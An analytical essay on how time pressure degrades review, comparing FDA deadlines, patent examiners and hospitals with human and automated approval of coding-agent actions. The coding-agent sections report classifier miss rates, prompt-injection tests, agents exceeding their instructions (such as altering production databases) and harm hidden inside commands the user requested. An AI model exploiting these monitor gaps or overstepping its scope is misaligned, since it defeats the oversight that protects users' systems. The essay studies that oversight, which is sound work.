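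Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. Under the stopping rule, however, a reviewer who correctly believes that errors have become rarer should spend less time looking for them. The longer delays would also fit a rising price of time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. They also have no data on how long people spent actively reading it, so they can't separate the effects of trust, habit and hurry.

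### The case for shorter reviews

Because delay does damage, checking past a certain point does more harm than good. In the example, where delay costs $5 a minute, a ten-minute review costs $50 in time and leaves an expected loss of 13 cents, while approving the request unread has an expected cost of $20. Any review longer than 3.2 minutes costs the company more than no review.

Counting the outside loss doesn't remove this limit. With a full loss of $10,000, the best review takes six minutes and costs about $40 in time and expected damage, while a ten-minute review costs $51. Delay can also harm outsiders, just as errors can, if customers can't book until an agent's repair goes through. If an outage raises the full price of time to $50 a minute, the best review lasts 1.4 minutes, even counting everyone's losses.

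Doctors and other diagnosticians face a similar choice when running one more test would delay other people in the queue. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) model this choice in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*. A later laboratory study, *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, tested how well people make it. Participants stopped testing too soon when the queue was short and continued too long when it was long. Their diagnoses were less accurate than they could have been, and congestion costs were still higher than necessary. If reviewers of agents' requests behave similarly, some of them should hurry more when the queue is long and take more time when it is short.

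Skipping review can also be justified if someone has measured the error rate. In another test in *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer checked every line of 20 reports and found nothing to correct. Producing the reports with a cheaper model and then reviewing them cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model write them without review, and took 3.2 times as long. The cheaper model had made no errors of its own in 140 reports, which put its error rate below 2.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That was low enough to justify dropping the review at the prices in the test.

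The defence depends on knowing roughly what a missed error would cost, and underestimating that cost is more expensive than overestimating it. When delay costs $5 a minute, a company that treats a $10,000 loss as a $1,000 one reviews for 1.4 minutes, at an average extra cost of $67 per request to itself and others. A company that treats a $1,000 loss as a $10,000 one reviews for six minutes and wastes $14.

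## Evidence from drug approval, patents and hospitals

The data on AI agents can't yet separate the effects of hurry from those of trust or habit. Older review systems allow better tests, because their records show how much time reviewers had and how some of their decisions turned out years later. The evidence is strongest for patents, where researchers followed the same reviewers as the patent office cut their review time. The evidence from drug approval is suggestive but rests on few cases. In hospitals, the clearest harm comes from prolonged strain rather than hurry.

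### How industry fees put drug reviews on a clock

In the two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for deciding whether a new drug could go on sale, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies would pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA would meet targets for speed.

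According to *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007), the FDA had to act on 90 per cent of priority drugs within 6 months and 90 per cent of standard drugs within 12 months. Priority drugs are those that offer a significant improvement on existing treatments. A 1997 law shortened the limit for standard drugs to 10 months.

The fee programme lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and the FDA risked losing the programme if it missed the targets. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress…*.

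A decision counts towards the FDA's target only if it is made on time. Once a review is late, another month's delay makes no difference to the target, so the pressure on reviewers peaks just before the deadline and then drops. The deadline pressed reviewers to reach a decision but not necessarily to approve the drug, because the FDA could also meet it by turning the drug down and sending the work back to the company.

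### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tested whether review deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions. Using data on 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month.

Under the 6-month deadline, the approval rate for priority drugs was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the rate peaked in the twelfth month under the first law and, after Congress moved the deadline, in the tenth, although the drop after the tenth month was too small to be statistically reliable. Because the peak moved with the deadline, the deadline probably caused it.

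It is harder to tell whether these approvals were less safe. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious warning on a drug's label.

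The FDA objected at once. It couldn't reproduce the results, and its own records of approval times differed from the study's. Its economist Clark Nardinelli then published a letter pointing out errors in the study. Carpenter conceded some of them, including four or five missing black-box warnings, but replied that the FDA's records had omitted warnings too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives the corrected rates, which cover one more year of approvals.

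| Version | Approved just before a deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2008 | 14% of 97 drugs had severe problems | 3% of 216 drugs |
| Corrected, July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrections reduced the ratio between the two groups from more than four to about three. The percentages correspond to roughly 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few drugs could noticeably change the result. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from 2 to 18 percentage points.

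Another objection concerned the comparison between drugs approved near the deadline and drugs approved at other times. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If he was right, the drugs approved at other times were a small and unusual group. In Carpenter's corrected data, only 28 per cent of drugs were approved in the last two months before the deadline, so the two sides evidently disagreed about which drugs to count as near it.

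The 2012 analysis covers 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. It adjusts for the disease each drug treats, the year of submission, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's approval record. After these adjustments, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Both estimates are very imprecise. The published standard errors imply 95 per cent ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. These drugs also had about 70 per cent more safety alerts.

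The main weakness is that drugs were not randomly assigned to approval in the last two months before a deadline. A drug with an awkward safety record takes longer to assess, so it may reach the deadline because it is risky. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by matching similar drugs, and by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage before deadlines existed. The pattern held in both checks, but neither can account for a risk that FDA reviewers noticed and the data don't record.

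If the deadlines did cause harm, they may have done so by rushing the final steps of the review. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had too little time at the end of the process, when the agency consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under the deadline laws were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an expert panel. A rushed label could explain a later black-box warning even if approving the drug was the right decision.

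The 1992 bargain also included more staff for the FDA. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 staff the agency added. Some of the speed credited to the deadlines therefore probably came from hiring. Carpenter argued in 2008 that Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on extra reviewers. That choice resembles the one between hurrying one reviewer and adding a second. Carpenter and colleagues don't claim that the deadlines did more harm than good, since patients also gained from getting effective drugs sooner.

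### Patent examiners who lose hours with each promotion

An examiner at the US Patent Office searches the prior art (earlier patents and publications) to decide whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to a specialist. By law, the examiner must grant the patent unless they can state a reason for refusal. Finding a reason takes time, while a grant needs almost no justification. An examiner who runs out of time is therefore likely to wrongly grant patents more often than they wrongly refuse them.

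The patent office allots hours to each application based on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allotment by 10 to 15 per cent. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to measure how review time affects examiners' decisions.

The researchers collected about 1.16 million applications that the patent office had decided by July 2012 and identified the pay grades of nearly 9,000 examiners. They compared the same examiner at different grades, so the results don't simply reflect a tendency for lenient examiners to rise higher. Supervisors also assign applications more or less at random within small specialist groups, so a newly promoted examiner shouldn't receive better inventions than before.

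| Pay grade | Hours allotted, compound tools | Hours allotted, artificial intelligence | Change in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | Same change, with years of experience separated out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
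| GS-13, signs some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

As a patent examiner is promoted from pay grade GS-7 to GS-14, the hours allotted to each application fall by about half and the examiner's grant rate rises by 10 to 19 percentage points. The average grant rate in the data is 68 per cent.

Examiners also seem to search less at higher grades. In issued patents, the examiner rather than the applicant supplied an average of 55 per cent of the cited prior art. That share was 5 points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, but only 2 points lower once Frakes and Wasserman separated out the effect of experience. The share of rejections based on obviousness also fell by 5 points, from an average of 45 per cent. Obviousness takes especially long to establish because the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources.

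Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the additional patents were weaker by looking at about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Both offices allowed 44 per cent of these inventions on average. The share was 7 percentage points lower for patents from GS-14 examiners than for those from GS-7 examiners. This measure of validity is indirect, but the result is consistent with the others.

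### Hours, habit or less supervision?

Patent examiners' grant rates jump when they are promoted and eventually decline while they stay at the same grade. After nine years at GS-14, their grant rates are over 5 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. This helps to rule out habit, because if examiners were simply getting used to approving applications, their grant rates should keep rising between promotions. By contrast, Yu and colleagues found that people reviewing code from AI agents approved more as they gained experience.

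Reduced supervision is a more serious alternative explanation. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign some or all of their decisions without a senior colleague's approval, so a higher grant rate might reflect unchecked carelessness. Frakes and Wasserman point out that grants also rose after earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. The drop in rejections was concentrated in the kind that takes the most time. However, they acknowledge that supervisors may informally relax their checks at every promotion. The study also relies on the hours the office allots, which may differ from the hours an examiner spends.

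In 2010, the patent office gave every examiner two more hours per application, which provides a test that doesn't involve promotions. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), Frakes and Wasserman report that the quality of secondary drug patents jumped after this change. These patents cover features other than the active ingredient, such as whether the patient takes a drug as a capsule or a cream. Quality again means how well the patents stood up to outside tests, including whether the European office allowed the same invention.

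In the same study, the share of an examiner's secondary drug patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points after a single promotion. Patents on active ingredients showed no such effect, apparently because a chemical structure is clearly defined and easier to search for. The effect on secondary patents was also weaker when the examiner may have had the European office's search report. Losing time therefore seems to do the most harm when a check is difficult and nobody else has already done the search.

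### Is a thorough examination worth its cost?

The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) that examining every patent more thoroughly may not be worth the cost. Few patents end up in court, so it could be cheaper to examine all of them lightly and let judges look closely at the few that matter. This argument applies the logic of the stopping rule to a system where a second, more expensive check follows the first.

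Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time to examine each application as a GS-7 examiner. Under assumptions they describe as conservative, the resulting savings in legal costs would exceed the additional payroll.

Frakes and Wasserman's study of drug patents also counts what people pay while a weak patent remains in force. A secondary patent can keep cheaper generic copies of a drug off the market after the original patent expires. They estimate that giving examiners 50 per cent more time on one year's worth of secondary applications would bring generics to market a combined 16.9 years sooner across all the drugs affected. The savings in legal costs alone would cover the cost of the examiners' extra time, and buyers of existing drugs would gain far more than that.

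This is a good reply to the narrow claim that courts are cheaper than examiners, because a court corrects a weak patent only after somebody challenges it, and buyers pay higher prices in the meantime. It doesn't settle the wider question, because earlier competition also makes developing new drugs less profitable, as Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge. The overall result depends on how many drugs companies would no longer develop.

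Delay also has a cost in the patent system. With a fixed budget, spending more hours on each application means fewer decisions and a longer backlog. Frakes and Wasserman cite an estimate that an additional year of waiting could cost the world economy close to $12 billion. They don't claim to know how much time each application should get, but they suggest that the patent office may lean too far towards speed because a backlog is easier to see and measure than the quality of a review. In *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), they recommend giving more time to experienced examiners in particular, since time limits appear to constrain them most.

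### Hospitals under load

Unlike the patent data, hospital records show how busy people were when they did the work, although hospital staff treat patients rather than approve requests. In *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* (2009), Diwas KC and Christian Terwiesch studied patient transport and cardiothoracic surgery.

Patient transport and surgical staff both worked faster when they were busier. A 20 per cent increase in load took 30 seconds off the time to transport a patient, and a 10 per cent increase shortened a surgical patient's stay by two days. But when the load stayed high for a long period, which KC and Terwiesch call overwork, the surgical unit slowed down. A 1 per cent increase in overwork lengthened stays by six hours, and a 10 per cent increase was associated with a 2 per cent higher likelihood of death.

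These results separate two explanations that can't be told apart in the data on AI agents. A reviewer would speed up when a queue forms if delay had worse consequences, while slowing down after a long busy period looks like fatigue. KC and Terwiesch link deaths to overwork, so their study is stronger evidence of harm to patients from sustained strain than from a brief rush.

The hospital study's main weakness is that its data are observational. A surgical unit may be busy because it is treating sicker patients, and statistical adjustments can remove only the differences that appear in the records. A shorter stay also isn't necessarily worse care, since it can be sensible to send a healthy patient home to free a bed.

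KC and Terwiesch's later paper, *An Econometric Analysis of Patient Flows in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* (2012), found that patients left intensive care earlier when the unit was full and were then more likely to return. For less severely ill patients, early discharge still freed capacity overall. Among the sickest, readmissions took up so much capacity that early discharge left the unit with fewer beds at its busiest times. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model, hurried work likewise returns as repairs and can lengthen the queue.

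The harm may also appear suddenly rather than building steadily. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, in *Stress on the Ward* (2015), analysed 82,280 patients in 83 German hospitals and found that deaths rose once occupancy passed about 92.5 per cent. Occupancy above that level accounted for one in seven deaths among the patients exposed to it. If this is right, an average effect like KC and Terwiesch's could overstate the danger on an ordinary day and understate it in a nearly full hospital. The threshold is based on beds rather than staff time, so it is a poor guide to how busy a reviewer can safely be.

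Time pressure can make people more cautious rather than more permissive. David Chan's *The Efficiency of Slacking Off* (2018) reports that emergency physicians near the end of their shifts accepted fewer new patients and spent less time on those they took, but ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital. The easy choice for a physician with no time to reach a confident diagnosis is a cautious and expensive one, whereas a patent examiner with no time to search finds it easier to approve.

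### What carries over to approving an agent's actions

An approval gate can have deadlines like the FDA's, such as a prompt's time limit, a scheduled release or a cache expiry. The FDA data suggest that decisions would bunch just before these deadlines. A company could check for this in its own logs, which should already record when each request arrived and when somebody answered it. Bunching would show that the deadline affects the timing of decisions. To test whether it also affects their quality, the company would have to compare how often reviewers catch planted errors just before the deadline and at other times.

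The patent results matter most for companies that set reviewers a quota. As in a patent office, approving is easier than refusing. A reviewer can approve an agent's action with one keystroke, but must find something wrong with it to refuse it sensibly. Hurried reviewers will therefore probably approve too much. A gate that refuses requests when time runs out would have a different bias, closer to that of the emergency physicians. Supervisors assign patent applications to examiners, so the patent evidence can't show what happens when impatient people choose their reviewer. That problem is closer to the one with inspectors chosen by those they inspect.

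Hospital studies suggest that a company should track how long reviewers have been busy as well as how many requests are waiting. A short burst of requests may only make reviewers faster, while weeks near full capacity could make them slower and less accurate.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to human oversight of AI agents. A patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application and handles about two a week, and FDA reviews last for months. An examiner whose 20-hour search is cut in half still has ten hours, but someone with one minute instead of two to check an agent's command might be able to read it without having time to find out which database it will change. Someone who approves dozens of actions a day is also much more likely to decide out of habit than someone who decides two cases a week.

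Training also differs. Patent examiners work in a narrow technical field, senior ones have passed tests in patent law, and the office samples their work for errors. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time would usually decide correctly. That assumption is much weaker for a developer approving commands in an unfamiliar system. Extra minutes won't help a reviewer who wouldn't recognise the mistake.

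Companies that run agents can study how time pressure affects review more easily than the FDA or a hospital can. A company can randomly give requests a short or a long time limit, plant errors among them and count how many the reviewers catch. The harm from a bad drug approval can take years to emerge, and a hospital could not reasonably assign patients to an overcrowded ward for an experiment.

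## Permission prompts and automated reviewers in coding agents

Anthropic has planted dangerous commands to test how well people review Claude Code's actions. In August 2026 it made an automated check the default reviewer, so most sessions now rarely stop for human review. Whether this weakened oversight depends on how many dangerous actions human reviewers were catching and why they missed others.

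### How people answered the prompts

Time pressure could explain why Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans, even if those users are not careless. Rejecting a bad plan saves the developer from waiting for useless work, whereas refusing a command usually delays the work and protects against a harm that seldom occurs.

Approval rates are weak evidence here, since OpenAI's automated reviewer, which assesses every request it receives, also approves about 99 per cent of them. Users' settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed every shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which permits almost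 as much, because a Python program can delete files or launch other programs. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Either way, at least about half of the people who wrote a rule gave the agent nearly unlimited access.

Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

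OpenAI saw the same behaviour among its own staff, a sizable minority of whom allowed all commands beginning with "python". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues from this that friction harms security, because frustrated users turn off the restrictions, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands they don't understand.

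*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the damage apparent. These numbers can't show which practice is riskier, because the reports don't include sessions that went well.

An independent survey suggests that people review permission requests selectively. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, but 77 per cent said they look more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges.

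Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who were aware of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to often approve actions this way than the rest (70 per cent against 43 per cent). That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more casually.

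### From an option to the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional research preview for customers on its Team plan. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to turning off permission checks, for people who wanted to start a large task and walk away. The company still advised users to run it in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage.

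On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already set a different one. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens the check uses. Enterprise customers and developers who pay by the token still had to opt in, though the company planned to change that within about a month. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week.

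To follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally, a developer now has to remember to leave the default mode.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished code changes in the morning. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users produce about 25 per cent more code changes, although keen users may already have been more productive.

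### How the automated reviewer decides

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files freely and make edits inside the project, which developers can undo through version control. Users' narrow permission rules still apply, but auto mode ignores very broad ones such as the Python rule. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model with instructions on which actions to block.

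The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
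| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage prevents about 800 needless blocks in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through more of the dangerous ones. The cost of interrupting work therefore affects the catch rate of automated reviewers as well as human ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds the output of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans that output and warns the agent about suspicious content.

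Suppose the booking company's developer asked only for a second phone number field, and the agent tries to change the production database. The classifier should block the command, because the default rules cover changes to shared resources and the developer didn't mention production. If the developer had asked the agent to apply the change to the production database, the classifier would probably allow it.

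When the automated reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer method or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. If it can't ask anyone, the run ends. Meta's automated approval of code changes, by contrast, sends risky changes to a person.

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. When Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow it, instead of the user. OpenAI's documentation describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

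Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 needed approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

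The Codex reviewer has more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), it reads shortened versions of earlier command output and can perform read-only lookups. This also exposes it to more text that an attacker may have written.

### The planted-command experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

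The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures for the disagreements make it possible to work out all four combinations:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

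The human testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes a similar decline in its simulation of a tiring reviewer, but that reviewer starts out perfect. The testers missed about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue during the session can account for only a small part of their failures.

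Even that decline may not be entirely due to fatigue. People who approve quickly may get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 prompts could have been more careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

The design probably exaggerates how badly developers review their own agents. The testers had no project, customers or data to lose, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

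The test may also have suited the classifier, which looks for actions that don't match the user's request. A command that replaces another prompt has little to do with that request. The 52 real cases were harder because the agent's action at least resembled the task. Anthropic calls the 17 per cent miss rate in those cases "the honest number". However, those cases can't be used to compare the classifier with people, since some entered the sample because an employee had refused the action.

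### Harm in real sessions

To see how auto mode performs in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm score of 7 means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

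Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode involved harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These shares cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, perhaps because those sessions run longer and contain more actions, the rate of serious harm per session would be the same in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

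Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode when changing production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed well.

A language model graded the actions, and it may miss the same dangers as the classifier. A harmful action that both missed would count as harmless.

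### Attacks by outside testers

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

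Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times against each model:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with the automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

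The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so the test reveals little about how much auto mode helps. Auto-review faced more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it stopped over two-thirds of them. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

Neither test involved human reviewers, so these results can't show whether people would have done better or worse.

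### What a command doesn't reveal

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) independently tested Claude Code's auto mode on 682 tasks in which a reasonable request can lead an agent to cause harm. Harm still occurred in 14.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 19.7 per cent when an agent ran without any approval. The two setups used different software around the agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate auto mode's effect.

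Auto mode did much worse when the researchers hid the harm in a program that the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 62.7 per cent of those 102 tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to run "make migrate" to change the structure of a database, and the program makes the change but also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested.

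The researchers' system first runs each command in an isolated copy and shows an automated reviewer the effects. When it replaced auto mode's classifier and nothing else changed, harm in the hidden-program tasks fell to 6.9 per cent. This suggests that the classifier's main problem was a lack of information rather than too much leniency.

The test doesn't measure how Anthropic's deployed product performs, because Wu, Chen and colleagues used a different company's model as the agent and an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier. But a more capable classifier would still have trouble judging a program whose contents it can't see, as would a human reviewer who sees only "make migrate".

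### Better prompts

People catch more unsafe requests when the permission prompt gives more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to decide on 12 requests each, half of which were unsafe. In one, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from the full invoices.

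Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

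Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it around the consequences may have helped further, but with 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

Even with the short description, the volunteers refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The two rates aren't comparable, because the volunteers had reason to be alert: half of the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. But the differences between prompts suggest that part of the failure in coding agents comes from poor information. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in the products they examined show a raw command on a single line.

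Better information also takes longer to read. The prompt with the most information doubled the median decision time, adding 17 seconds. For a developer who answers 100 prompts a day, that would add 28 minutes a day. A company that wants better human review therefore has to reduce the number of prompts or accept a longer wait.

### Habit or hurry?

None of these experiments varied the cost of waiting. Habit or fatigue could explain why the testers' catch rate declined. Their poor performance early in the session could have several causes, including low stakes, uninformative prompts and a wish to finish quickly. Anthropic doesn't report how long the testers spent on each decision.

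The best evidence of hurry comes from Salerno and colleagues' interviews. One practitioner described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding not to read anything. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. In the survey, 42 per cent said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning "because of time, fatigue, or information overload". Because that answer combines three causes, it doesn't show how much each one matters.

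The standing rules are stronger evidence that friction leads people to remove reviews altogether. But each prompt causes two kinds of friction, because the developer has to stop and click and the agent has to wait. A developer who stays at the keyboard may care mostly about the clicking. When an agent runs overnight, the wait matters far more, since one unanswered prompt can waste the whole night.

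Anthropic could separate these costs by changing what the agent does while a prompt is open. The agent would continue other work in a random half of sessions and stop in the other half, with the same prompts and number of clicks in both. If people caught fewer planted commands when the agent stopped, even at the first prompt, the cost of waiting would be the likely reason.

### Did a better safeguard replace a weak one?

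On one reading of these events, friction reduced human judgement because users found the prompts tiresome, weakened them with broad rules, and then got a product that rarely prompts them. Mitchell and colleagues object to this direction of design in general, and argue that developers should add friction at important moments to make people think and should measure whether the review works. They also warn of a feedback loop in which agents trained on approvals from tired reviewers may learn to produce requests that people approve without thinking.

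The classifier's mistakes give this reading some support. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The developer who wrote the request knows what it meant. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

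On the other reading, friction revealed that permission prompts had never been a good safeguard. A prompt that people approve out of habit offers little protection, and a quarter of sessions had no prompts at all. Auto mode adds a check to those sessions, even if the check is flawed.

The second reading fits the evidence better for everyday commands. Anthropic sells the product and designed the main experiment, and the testers had little at stake. But to match the classifier, developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and higher stakes alone seem unlikely to close that gap. If they wouldn't, the cost of waiting reduced human review here without letting more errors through.

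The case for replacing human approval with a classifier is much weaker for high-stakes changes. Nobody has compared the classifier with a qualified engineer who receives a few well-explained requests and has time to examine them. The prompts that auto mode replaced were frequent and uninformative, and the person answering them usually wanted the agent to continue, so the failure of those prompts is poor evidence about what a well-designed approval gate could achieve.

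### The requests that still reach a person

Automated review still leaves a few requests for people to decide, and these are likely to be the difficult ones. The one relevant experiment had discouraging results on whether people judge such requests better when software has taken away the routine prompts, although it seems reasonable to expect that they would.

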